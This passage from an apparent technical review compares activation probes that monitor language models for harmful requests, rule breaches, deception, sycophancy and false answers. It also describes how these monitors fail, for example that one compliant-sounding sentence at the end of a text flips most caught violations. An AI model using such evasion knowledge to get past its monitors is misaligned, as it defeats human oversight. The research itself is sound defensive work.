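Top-K pooling loses its advantage on the high-stakes datasets, where the linear attention probe beats it by 3.2 points on Llama, 2.4 on Qwen and 4.4 on Gemma. Even the plain mean beats top-K pooling on all three models. However, He and colleagues write that their method trails the strongest baseline by at most 1.4%.

He et al. suggest two reasons. The high-stakes texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons exchanges, so they have less room for sustained evidence. The definition of "high-stakes" is also looser than the rules on weapons, which experts helped to write.

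Length is at most part of the explanation. It fits what is known about dilution, since rules that focus on the highest-scoring windows have more to gain on long texts, but the two longest high-stakes datasets, ToolACE and MT Samples, give opposite results. Both average about 800 tokens. On ToolACE, top-K pooling was the best of the six probes for Llama and Qwen. On MT Samples, a set of medical reports, it came last for Qwen and Gemma and second to last for Llama. Signs of a serious condition may run through a whole medical report, and averaging only the top eight windows would discard most of them.

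In the chemistry test, the harmless texts matter as much as the pooling rule and can change which rule scores higher. All seven comparisons use the same harmful requests. With Llama, the attention probe scored 98.8 when the harmless texts were exam questions and 57.4 when they were random conversations from WildChat. The softmax probe, which has the same linear readout, scored 78.3 and 83.8 on the same two sets. Differences in length could contribute, since exam questions are probably much shorter than the attack exchanges, and rules that resemble a maximum tend to give longer texts higher scores.

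The reversal on high-stakes texts also depends on the metric. By ordinary AUROC, top-K pooling still leads there by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Log-space AUROC is noisy on the smallest dataset, MTS Dialog, which has 43 harmless texts. One false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%, so about two thirds of the score depends on the harmless text that the probe ranks highest. Without this dataset, attention would still lead top-K pooling in log-space AUROC on all three models, by 2.4 points on Llama, 1.2 on Qwen and 4.0 on Gemma.

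## Moderation benchmarks: changing the readout and the pooling separately

The MLP that performed worse than linear scores on the weapons exchanges had its own pooling rule, so it was a poor test of the nonlinear explanation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. It averages each prompt's activations over all tokens, then compares several ways of reading that average, from a weighted sum to small neural networks. Every probe receives the same single vector per prompt and cannot select tokens, so any gain over the linear probe must come from the readout or its training.

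### Products of coordinates

Their own readout, the truncated polynomial classifier, starts from a linear probe and adds products of coordinates. If z is the average activation, the version with products of two coordinates is

score = b + w·z + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

Higher degrees add products of three, four and five coordinates.

Suppose one coordinate is +1 if a prompt is about an attack and −1 if it is about a safeguard. Another is +1 if the user wants the attack or safeguard to succeed and −1 if the user wants it to fail. Helping an attack succeed is harmful, and so is making a safeguard fail.

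| z₁ | z₂ | Harmful? | Linear score | z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attack) | 1 (succeed) | yes | w₁ + w₂ + b | 1 |
| −1 (safeguard) | −1 (fail) | yes | −w₁ − w₂ + b | 1 |
| 1 (attack) | −1 (fail) | no | w₁ − w₂ + b | −1 |
| −1 (safeguard) | 1 (succeed) | no | −w₁ + w₂ + b | −1 |

As in the earlier exclusive-or example, no weighted sum ranks both harmful prompts above both harmless ones, but the product alone does.

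Giving every product its own weight would be far too expensive. An activation of Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 coordinates, which means 29 million weights for the pairs and about 4.5 quintillion for the products of five. Oldfield and colleagues instead raise a few weighted sums to a power:

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

Each uₖᵣ is a trained direction and each λₖᵣ a trained coefficient. Expanding a power of a sum gives products of its terms. In the example, z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)², so two directions are enough. The whole polynomial has 1.38 million parameters on Gemma, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

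They train the linear probe first, freeze it, train the second-degree terms on top, freeze those, and so on. A monitor can then stop at any degree, and it can skip the higher-degree terms when the lower ones give a confident answer. This shortcut often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe, because most prompts did not need the higher-degree terms.

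### At most 1.4 points on WildGuardMix

The main dataset is WildGuardMix, with 86,800 training and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. The other is BeaverTails, whose labels apply to question-and-answer pairs, so they are only a rough guide to whether the question itself is harmful.

The linear baseline is logistic regression with the best of six penalty strengths. The MLP has one hidden layer and as many parameters as the polynomial, which gives it 257 hidden units on Gemma. Its settings are the best of 27 combinations. A "bilinear" probe has only second-degree terms. Each probe reads whichever of two layers did better on validation data. Scores are F1 in percent, averaged over five seeds.

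| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial | Polynomial's gain | Gain on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 | 2.79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 | 2.21 |

On WildGuardMix, the polynomial gained 0.9 points on average over the linear probe and the MLP gained 0.5. These gains are small for a test set of this size. If two probes classify 5% of 1,700 prompts differently, the difference in their accuracy has a 95% margin of about ±1.1 points, and averaging over seeds doesn't reduce it. The gains on BeaverTails are larger and almost the same for the MLP and the polynomial. I see no reason to dismiss the BeaverTails gains as label noise, because random noise would shrink a real gap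 rather than create one, but they may partly reflect how models tend to answer the questions.

The nonlinear probes had a much clearer lead on the validation prompts, a random fifth of the training data. With Qwen, the polynomial probe scored 97.62 on these prompts and the linear probe 95.77, but the lead nearly disappeared on the test set. Much of what the extra terms learned seems specific to the training collection.

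### A better layer removes most of the gain

Tuning a linear probe involves choosing the layer as well as the penalty. Oldfield and colleagues also tested six layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Both probes had their best validation score at layer 12, where the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test set and the polynomial probe 84.78. The polynomial probe's gain is therefore 0.16 points at layer 12, compared with 1.24 at layer 16. On Llama-3.1-8B, both probes again had their best validation score at layer 12, where the gain is 0.39 points.

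One explanation is that a later layer has already turned some of the information into a form that is harder to read linearly. The polynomial can recover part of it, but so can moving the probe a few layers earlier, without extra computation. There is no layer sweep for gpt-oss, which had the largest gain on WildGuardMix, so it is unclear whether that gain would hold at other layers.

The same caution applies to the gains by type of harm. The polynomial's accuracy was almost 10 points higher than the linear probe's on requests for private information about individuals and on social stereotypes and discrimination. These figures come from layer 40 of Gemma, where the linear probe is weaker than at layer 32 (an F1 of 86.86, compared with 88.03). The polynomial gained 1.6 points overall at layer 40, so most other categories must have gained much less. The categories are also small. In one with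 80 test prompts, a 10-point gain would be eight prompts. Picking out the largest of many noisy gains also exaggerates the real difference.

The best evidence for the nonlinear readout comes from a change of dataset. The probes trained on WildGuardMix at layer 40 also scored ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic:

| Probe | Toxic prompts caught, of 366 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 4,717 | F1 |
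|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 288 | 591 | 46.27 |
| Polynomial | 301 | 377 | 57.66 |

The polynomial probe separates these prompts better than the linear probe. Changing the linear probe's threshold could not have closed the gap, because a threshold that reduced its false positives could not also have increased its true positives. The experiment did not include a linear probe at layer 32, which might also have transferred better. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the gain was 2.8 points of F1.

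### What a product of averages can detect

Even a solid gain here would not show that single tokens encode harm nonlinearly. A squared score of the average activation expands into a sum over pairs of tokens:

(u·z)² = (1/n²) ΣᵢΣⱼ (u·xᵢ)(u·xⱼ)

Only n of these n² pairs combine a token with itself, so in a 100-token prompt, 99% of the pairs combine two different tokens. The polynomial therefore mostly responds to features that occur together somewhere in the text, such as "attack" from one word and "fail" from another. An average of linear token scores misses such a combination even if each feature is linear.

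Products of averaged features do not counteract dilution. If two features are each present at 10 tokens out of 1,000 and zero elsewhere, their averages are 0.01 times their original size, and the product of the averages is 0.0001 times the original product. This design therefore tests nonlinearity fairly on prompts whose evidence is spread out, but poorly on long prompts with a short harmful passage.

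### Pooling over tokens, then over layers

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, by Gonzalo Ariel Meyoyan and Luciano Del Corro, runs roughly the opposite experiment. All its probes end in a linear classifier but differ in how they combine activations. Each probe first pools the tokens within every layer, then pools the resulting vectors into one. For Llama-3.2-3B, the first stage gives 29 vectors, one for each of the 28 layers and one for the input embeddings.

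The study compares three mechanisms and uses the same one for both stages:

- Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each coordinate. Only the final classifier has trained weights, about 3,000 of them.
- The scoring gate computes tanh(q·x) for each vector and turns the results into weights with a softmax. Every layer has its own q for its tokens, and one more q weights the layers, for about 100,000 parameters in all.
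- Multi-head self-attention lets every vector gather information from all the others before a mean or maximum combines them. It has about 35 million parameters.

The F1 scores rise in the same order on every safety test:

| Training data → test data | Model | Direct | Gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix → same | Llama-3.2-3B | 82.84 | 85.98 | 88.55 |
| ToxicChat → same | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.53 | 80.49 | 84.51 |
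| ToxicChat → same | gpt-oss-20b | 77.36 | 79.23 | 86.17 |
| ToxicChat → same | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.24 | 80.94 | 83.76 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.33 | 64.81 | 72.88 |

The self-attention probe nearly matches WildGuard, a dedicated moderation model with 7 billion parameters that scores 88.9 on WildGuardMix. But in a benchmark where the model wrote a single token, the probe raised the time per prompt from 26 to 40 milliseconds, while the gate raised it to 31.

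Self-attention versions with 18 million to 283 million parameters all scored between 82.8 and 84.5 on ToxicChat, with no consistent trend by size, so size alone does not explain the self-attention result. However, even the smallest version has much more capacity than the gate.

### Tokens or layers?

Meyoyan and Del Corro always change the token and layer stages together, so we can't tell from their results how much of a gain comes from each. Separating the two would take two more probes, one with the gate only on tokens and one with the gate only on layers, each using a plain mean for the other stage.

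A possible reason is the tanh in the gate's formula, which keeps every logit between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. Take the 1,000-token prompt from the first section, with 10 harmful tokens at +4 and the rest at −1. Even the most selective gate possible gives the 10 tokens only 7% of the weight, so the prompt scores −0.65, still below the harmless text at −0.5. A gate like this can reduce the weight of filler and formatting, but it can't make a short harmful passage outweigh the rest of a long prompt. The limit matters less when the gate is applied to 29 layers, because one layer's share of the weight can rise from 3.4% to 21%.

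The study's sentiment results also suggest that finding the right tokens isn't the gate's main benefit. If it were, longer texts would probably gain more, but the gate removed 17% of direct pooling's errors on full film reviews and 28% on short snippets from reviews. This is weak evidence, because the two datasets differ in other ways too.

Whether the gain comes from layers matters here, because pooling over layers is not pooling across tokens. Suppose a text has only one token. The tokens need no pooling, but the gate still computes

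score = Σₗ aₗ(w·x⁽ˡ⁾) + b

where x⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's activation at layer l and the weights aₗ depend on those same activations. That is a nonlinear readout of one token, even though the last step is linear. The weights do vary with the input in practice. On ToxicChat, the gate spread its weight over layers 17 to 28 for prompts it correctly called toxic, and put most of it on the last two layers for those it correctly called harmless. Some of what looks like a pooling gain in this study may therefore belong to the rival explanation.

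Direct pooling is also a weak baseline. Its classifier applies one set of weights to a blend of all the layers, whereas the linear probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* has separate weights for each layer. Separate weights would be a natural comparison because on Llama-3.2-3B they would need 89,000 parameters, about as many as the gate. Poor training may also have lowered direct pooling's scores. Over about 100 configurations on ToxicChat, its area under the precision-recall curve ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9, mostly depending on the learning rate, while self-attention stayed between 0.75 and 0.90. With mean pooling, direct pooling is logistic regression, which has no local minima that aren't global, so this sensitivity to the learning rate suggests that many of the runs stopped too early.

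### Comparing the two gains

At face value, better pooling is worth three to six points on WildGuardMix and a better readout about one. Because both studies used this dataset and a version of Llama-3.2-3B, their scores can be put side by side:

| Probe | F1 on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|
| Direct pooling over tokens and all layers | 82.84 |
| Linear, mean over tokens, layer 12 | 84.62 |
| Polynomial, mean over tokens, layer 12 | 84.78 |
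| Scoring gate | 85.98 |
| Self-attention | 88.55 |

A linear probe on the average activation of one good layer beats direct pooling over all layers. Compared with that probe, the polynomial scores 0.2 points higher, the gate 1.4 and self-attention 3.9. The gains from pooling are still larger than the polynomial's, but the gate's lead is less than half its original size.

I would not draw strong conclusions from these differences. Oldfield and colleagues used the base model, while Meyoyan and Del Corro used the instruction-tuned one, which has learned to refuse harmful requests and may represent harm more clearly. The two teams also trained and tuned their probes differently.

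The results differ on transfer to ToxicChat, where the polynomial gained 11.4 points of F1 over its linear baseline and the gate gained 11.5 over direct pooling. This comparison is even less reliable, because the models differ (Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.2-3B) and both baselines had clear room to improve. F1 also exaggerates changes when only 7% of the prompts are toxic, since a modest fall in the false positive rate removes a large share of all flags. Still, a nonlinear readout of a plain average gained about as much here as a learned weighting.

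The measured gain from pooling depends heavily on the baseline. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses probes on a model's written reasoning to predict whether its final answer will be harmful. Averaged over 28 combinations of model and training data, AUROC was 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.720 with the last token. Max pooling therefore gains about 20 points over using the last token, but only about one point over mean pooling.

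### One study that varies both

David and Fomin come closest to the two-by-two grid on malicious prompts. Besides their appended instructions, they report four probes on the unmodified input: a linear probe with mean pooling, one with an MLP at each token, an attention probe and MultiMax. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over nine held-out collections of attacks:

| Model and layer | Linear, mean | MLP | Attention | MultiMax |
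|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, layer 40 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B, layer 47 | 90.9 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 27 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 31 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 27 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 31 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 92.9 |

On average, the MLP and attention each gain 1.1 points over the linear mean. The MLP helps in all six rows, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, while attention's effect ranges from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 2.7.

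How these results bear on the two explanations depends on whether David and Fomin's attention probe contains an MLP, which they don't specify. They took their designs from Kramár and colleagues, whose attention probes contain one, but describe their own only as softmax-weighted. If its readout is linear, then a nonlinear readout and attention pooling each improve performance by about the same amount here, and the untested probe is the one that combines them. If it contains an MLP, the untested probe is attention with a linear readout, and replacing the MLP probe's pooling with attention adds less than 0.1 points on average.

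The MLP's gain may not come from the nonlinear readout alone, because an MLP applied to each token can also suppress irrelevant tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* compared MLP placements and found no sign of this under mean pooling, but the responses in its short-answer tests averaged only 6 to 35 tokens, so there were few irrelevant tokens to suppress.

The choice of layer again matters as much as changing the readout or the pooling. On Gemma, moving the linear mean probe from layer 47 to layer 40 raises its score by 3.0 points, more than switching to any other probe at layer 47 does. On Llama, moving it from layer 31 to layer 27 adds 1.5 points, but the MLP's advantage only falls from 1.4 points to 1.3.

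## Four 2026 studies that disagree on the best pooling rule

Four studies from May to October 2026 disagree on the best pooling rule. The last token, the mean and the maximum each come first in at least one comparison.

| What the probe detects | Readout | Rules compared | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of written rules | Linear | Last token, mean, maximum | Last token |
| Deception, high stakes, sycophancy | Linear | Last token, mean, attention | Depends on the behaviour |
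| Unsafe answers | Linear, on distances to reference texts | Mean, attention | Mean |
| False answers | MLP at each token | Mean, maximum | Maximum |

None of the four studies compares last-token, mean, maximum and attention pooling in the same test, so they disagree partly because they compared different rules.

### The last token wins when the evidence comes last

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that flag breaches of written rules, such as data-protection laws and platform policies. Each text states a rule and describes a case. For example, a rule might require personal data to be deleted within 90 days, and the case might describe a company that kept it for 400 days. The researchers removed a field that gave away the outcome.

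Their probe subtracts the average activation of the rule-breaking training texts from that of the compliant ones. It then scores a new text by how far it lies along the resulting direction. This "difference of means" is a linear readout. The AUROCs below are averages over 20 domains, all with Llama-3.2-1B:

| Pooling rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 |
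| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

A classifier that only counts words scored 0.896 on the same texts, above the two weakest pooling rules. In 9 of the 20 domains, the mean over all tokens also did not beat a random-direction baseline. Random directions score 0.714 on average, rather than 0.5, because the procedure picks the best of 17 layers on validation data.

Averaging itself does little harm here. About four fifths of the gap between the all-token mean and the last token disappears when the average covers only the response tokens, which presumably contain the case. The last-token probe scored 0.955 both when Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule and when they replaced it with one from an unrelated domain, so the rule adds nothing the probe can use. Averaging over the rule's tokens therefore only adds irrelevant variation.

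They also changed where the evidence appeared in the text, which makes this the most direct test of position among the four studies. When the text ended with the rule instead of the case, the last-token AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.668. Adding a single sentence in a compliant tone at the end flipped the verdict on 72.4% of the violations the probe had caught, while an opposite-verdict sentence at the start changed almost nothing. The last activation therefore mostly reflects what came just before it rather than the text as a whole, which is also why an appended question could help the suffix probe on bioweapons prompts.

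This is a serious weakness in a safeguard, since an attacker can usually choose how a prompt ends.

### Three behaviours and two linear estimators

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares five probes across different behaviours in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the probes pair an estimator, the paper's term for a way of fitting a linear readout, with either last-token or mean pooling. The two estimators are difference of means and logistic regression. The fifth probe is a one-head attention probe. None of the five has a nonlinear readout.

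For each behaviour, the first row below tests the probes on held-out texts of the same kind as the training data. The other rows use different data. In AI Liar, the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the instructions before it, while in Roleplaying the answers themselves differ. The table shows AUROC, with "DM" for difference of means and "LR" for logistic regression:

| Test set | DM, last | DM, mean | LR, last | LR, mean | Attention |
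|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, held-out | 0.948 | **1.000** | 0.996 | **1.000** | **1.000** |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.959 | **0.992** | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | **0.706** | 0.657 |
| High stakes, held-out | 0.885 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.993 | **0.996** |
| High stakes, HH-RLHF | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | **0.774** | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, held-out | **0.976** | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
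| Sycophancy, arithmetic | **0.879** | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

The position of the evidence in the text explains the main pattern well. With both estimators, last-token pooling beats mean pooling on sycophancy, where the replies differ mainly in their last word, but loses to it on high-stakes texts, where the evidence is more spread out. Attention pooling is never best on the four sets of new data but comes second on three of them. In one sycophantic reply, it put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's false answer.

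The layer choice may again exaggerate the last token's failure on high-stakes texts, because the study picked the layer where a difference-of-means probe with mean pooling did best on the training data. Even at that layer, the last token performed best on sycophancy.

Text length doesn't explain the pattern. The probe reads a median of six tokens in the deception training texts, and the sycophantic replies in the study's examples have 11 to 14 tokens. Both are very short, yet on held-out texts the mean does better on deception and the last token does better on sycophancy.

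The estimator can matter as much as the pooling rule. On Roleplaying, mean pooling scores 0.152 higher than the last token with logistic regression but 0.015 lower with the difference of means. On arithmetic, the last token's lead shrinks from 0.077 with the difference of means to 0.022 with logistic regression.

A likely reason is that the difference of means doesn't account for how much texts vary along each direction. The average of a templated reply still varies with the names and numbers in it, and logistic regression can learn to discount that variation. But logistic regression can also fit quirks of the training data, which may be why its last-token probe falls from 0.996 on held-out deception texts to 0.818 on AI Liar. AI Liar has only 54 examples, though, and the 95% interval around 0.818 is 0.70 to 0.93.

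This also bears on the compliance result, because Sadhu and colleagues compared the pooling rules using only the difference of means. Logistic regression might have narrowed mean pooling's deficit there too. They did compare estimators at the last token, where an MLP reached 0.966. A logistic probe matched or beat the difference of means at every training size, so the MLP's lead of 0.014 is weak evidence that these texts need a nonlinear readout.

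The ranking can also depend on the threshold. On HH-RLHF, the attention probe has a lower AUROC than the logistic mean probe. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it catches 7.3% of high-stakes conversations and the mean probe catches 5.1%, though both rates are too low to be much use.

### A better summary in a larger model, but not of long answers

A last-token probe depends on the language model to gather the evidence at the end, and a larger model may do this better. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* offers some evidence in its tests on false answers. Three models answered questions from four collections, with answers averaging 6 to 35 tokens, and another language model judged whether each answer was true. These are average AUROCs over the four collections:

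| Model | Last token | Top 10% of token scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.882 | 0.897 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.889 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.900 |

On the two smaller models, the last-token probe scores lower than the mean on all four collections. On the 70B model it scores higher on all four, though by only 0.001 on one of them. The last-token probe follows a design from earlier research and differs from the other detectors in more than its pooling, so this comparison isolates the effect of pooling less well than the one between the mean and the maximum. The reversal is still interesting because the same differences apply to every model.

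A large model alone does not make a last-token probe work well, since McKenzie and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B and their last-token probe did poorly. They used the same layer for every pooling rule, while *Max-pooling Network Revisited* chose the layer separately for each method, so the choice of layer could explain some of the difference.

The 70B model's advantage at the last token also disappears on longer answers. The study asked for detailed factual answers under two length limits, 256 and 1,024 tokens:

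| Model | Average tokens | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 188 | 0.648 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 391 | 0.748 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 237 | 0.619 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 922 | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 241 | 0.655 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 983 | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

Mean pooling now outperforms last-token pooling in every row. A long answer contains many separate claims, and an error in the second paragraph may have little effect on the last token's activation.

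The maximum's lead over the mean grows from 8.1 to 12.1 points on Mistral-Nemo and from 2.8 to 4.6 on the 70B model, where answers became about four times as long. On the 8B model, where answers only doubled in length, the lead falls from 1.3 to 1.0. Dilution would produce roughly this pattern, but the prompts and the share of false answers changed along with the length, so length may not be the cause.

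Last-token probes can also fail on long inputs because of truncation, since a probe can't use evidence beyond the cut, whatever its pooling rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested theirs on a benchmark whose cases usually exceed their length limit. The probe scored 0.46, no better than chance, and even the best layer, chosen in hindsight, reached only 0.53.

### Two different operations called a maximum

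On the short answers, the max-pooling detector beat the mean-pooling detector in all 12 pairs of model and dataset. Its lead ranged from 0.7 to 2.7 AUROC points, and the averages for each model ran from 1.5 to 2.1 points. Both detectors compute 256 ReLU features of the same kind at each token and pool each feature over the answer. They also had the same tuning budget, so they differ mainly in the pooling rule.

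Both detectors include the nonlinear step, so that step cannot by itself explain why max pooling did better. But max pooling's advantage seems to depend on it, because max pooling usually did worse than mean pooling on raw activations.

That largely reconciles this result with the compliance audit, where the maximum lost to the last token and to the mean over response tokens. The compliance probe scores one vector per text, so it probably took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations across tokens. If so, the maximum of raw coordinates does badly in both studies. The rule that won all 12 comparisons instead selects among features that training has shaped for the task.

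It also differs from taking the highest token score. The column "top 10% of token scores" shows the activation-only version of a detector called HaMI, which uses a small network to give each token a single score and averages the highest tenth of the scores. In an answer of 6 to 35 tokens, that is a few tokens at most, so the rule is close to taking the maximum score. HaMI did worse than the mean in 11 of the 12 pairs.

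If HaMI was trained equally well, the feature-wise maximum's advantage would come from taking each feature's highest value, whichever token it occurs on, rather than from focusing on the most suspicious token. For example, one feature might respond to a person's name and another to a date that doesn't fit that person. The detector can add up both, even though neither token looks false alone. But HaMI used a learning rate five times higher and an extra normalisation step, so training could account for part of the difference.

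*Max-pooling Network Revisited* gives another explanation, based on gradients, the signals used to adjust a network's weights during training. If a feature is active at 5 tokens of a 100-token answer, mean pooling sends about a twentieth as much gradient through those 5 tokens combined as max pooling sends through one of them. The study proves a general version of this for false answers, assuming that all other tokens contribute exactly nothing.

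The effect on real training is probably smaller, because the detectors were trained with the optimiser Adam, whose steps stay about the same size even if every gradient is 20 times weaker. The proof leaves out interference from irrelevant tokens that still contribute a signal, and this seems a more likely reason that mean pooling does worse.

### Few unsafe answers to learn from

Attention pooling consistently did worse than mean pooling in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, although attention can in principle reproduce the mean. To build probes that work on several language models without retraining, the study describes each token's activation by its angular distance to the activations of 600 reference texts, called anchors, and feeds these distances to a linear probe.

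Six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat. A moderation model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Training used 600 examples for each dataset and model. When tested on the same model it was trained on, the probe with mean pooling reached an AUROC of 94.6 on BeaverTails and 88.6 on Toxic-chat, on a scale of 0 to 100. The study describes the deficits of attention pooling as large but gives no figures.

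It suggests that the attention probe had too few unsafe examples to learn from. Depending on the model, only 2.0% to 12.2% of the BeaverTails answers and 8.7% to 11.3% of the Toxic-chat answers were unsafe, which leaves about 12 to 73 unsafe answers in a training set. A probe can reach a fairly low loss on such data by classifying nearly every answer as safe. An attention probe also has to learn which tokens matter, and it can learn little from safe answers about where harm appears.

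Class balancing, which gives the rare unsafe answers more weight in the loss, substantially helped the attention probe. It nearly closed the gap on BeaverTails when the study moved a probe from one model to another. The attention probe still did clearly worse on the original model, in transfer on Toxic-chat, and in the share of unsafe answers it caught at a false positive rate of 10%. Stronger weight decay brought only small further gains. Balancing did not help the mean probe, whose AUROC rose by 0.4 points in one of four comparisons and fell by 0.2 to 2.1 points in the others. This supports the idea that the scarcity of unsafe answers mainly hurts the learning of token weights.

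But rare positives can't be the whole explanation, because attention pooling came close to mean pooling on ordinary activations with the same answers and labels. Something about the anchored distances must also make the token weights harder to learn.

Short training may explain some of the gap between the attention probe and the mean probe. With 600 examples in batches of 64 and at most 20 passes through the data, the attention probe took no more than 200 steps of AdamW. At a learning rate of 0.001, each weight could move by only about 0.2. The mean probe was a logistic regression from a standard software library, which normally runs until it converges. A token's distances to the 600 anchors probably rise and fall together, so the useful differences between them would be small, and gradient steps learn small differences slowly. The study does not establish the cause. Training the mean probe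 with the same 200 steps would show how much of the gap comes from the optimiser.

The results by length also point to a learning problem. On BeaverTails, attention pooling nearly matched mean pooling on short answers but did much worse on long ones. If dilution were the main problem, attention should have improved relative to the mean on long answers. Instead, having more tokens seems to have given it more chances to weight the wrong ones. On Toxic-chat, the largest gap after balancing was on medium-length answers.

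False answers were about as rare in the training data for long factual answers. At the 1,024-token limit, the detectors had only 69 false answers to learn from on Mistral-Nemo and 35 on the 70B model, yet the maximum still beat the mean on both. The maximum has no separate query to train and selects tokens directly from the features, so it may depend less than attention on having many positive examples.

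A nonlinear readout also did worse than a linear one with 600 training examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* compared a linear probe with an MLP of 64 hidden units, both applied to ordinary activations averaged over the answer's tokens. The MLP scored 92.5 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Toxic-chat, while the linear probe scored 96.5 and 88.6. A probe that combined learned pooling with a linear readout scored close to the linear probe on the same activations.
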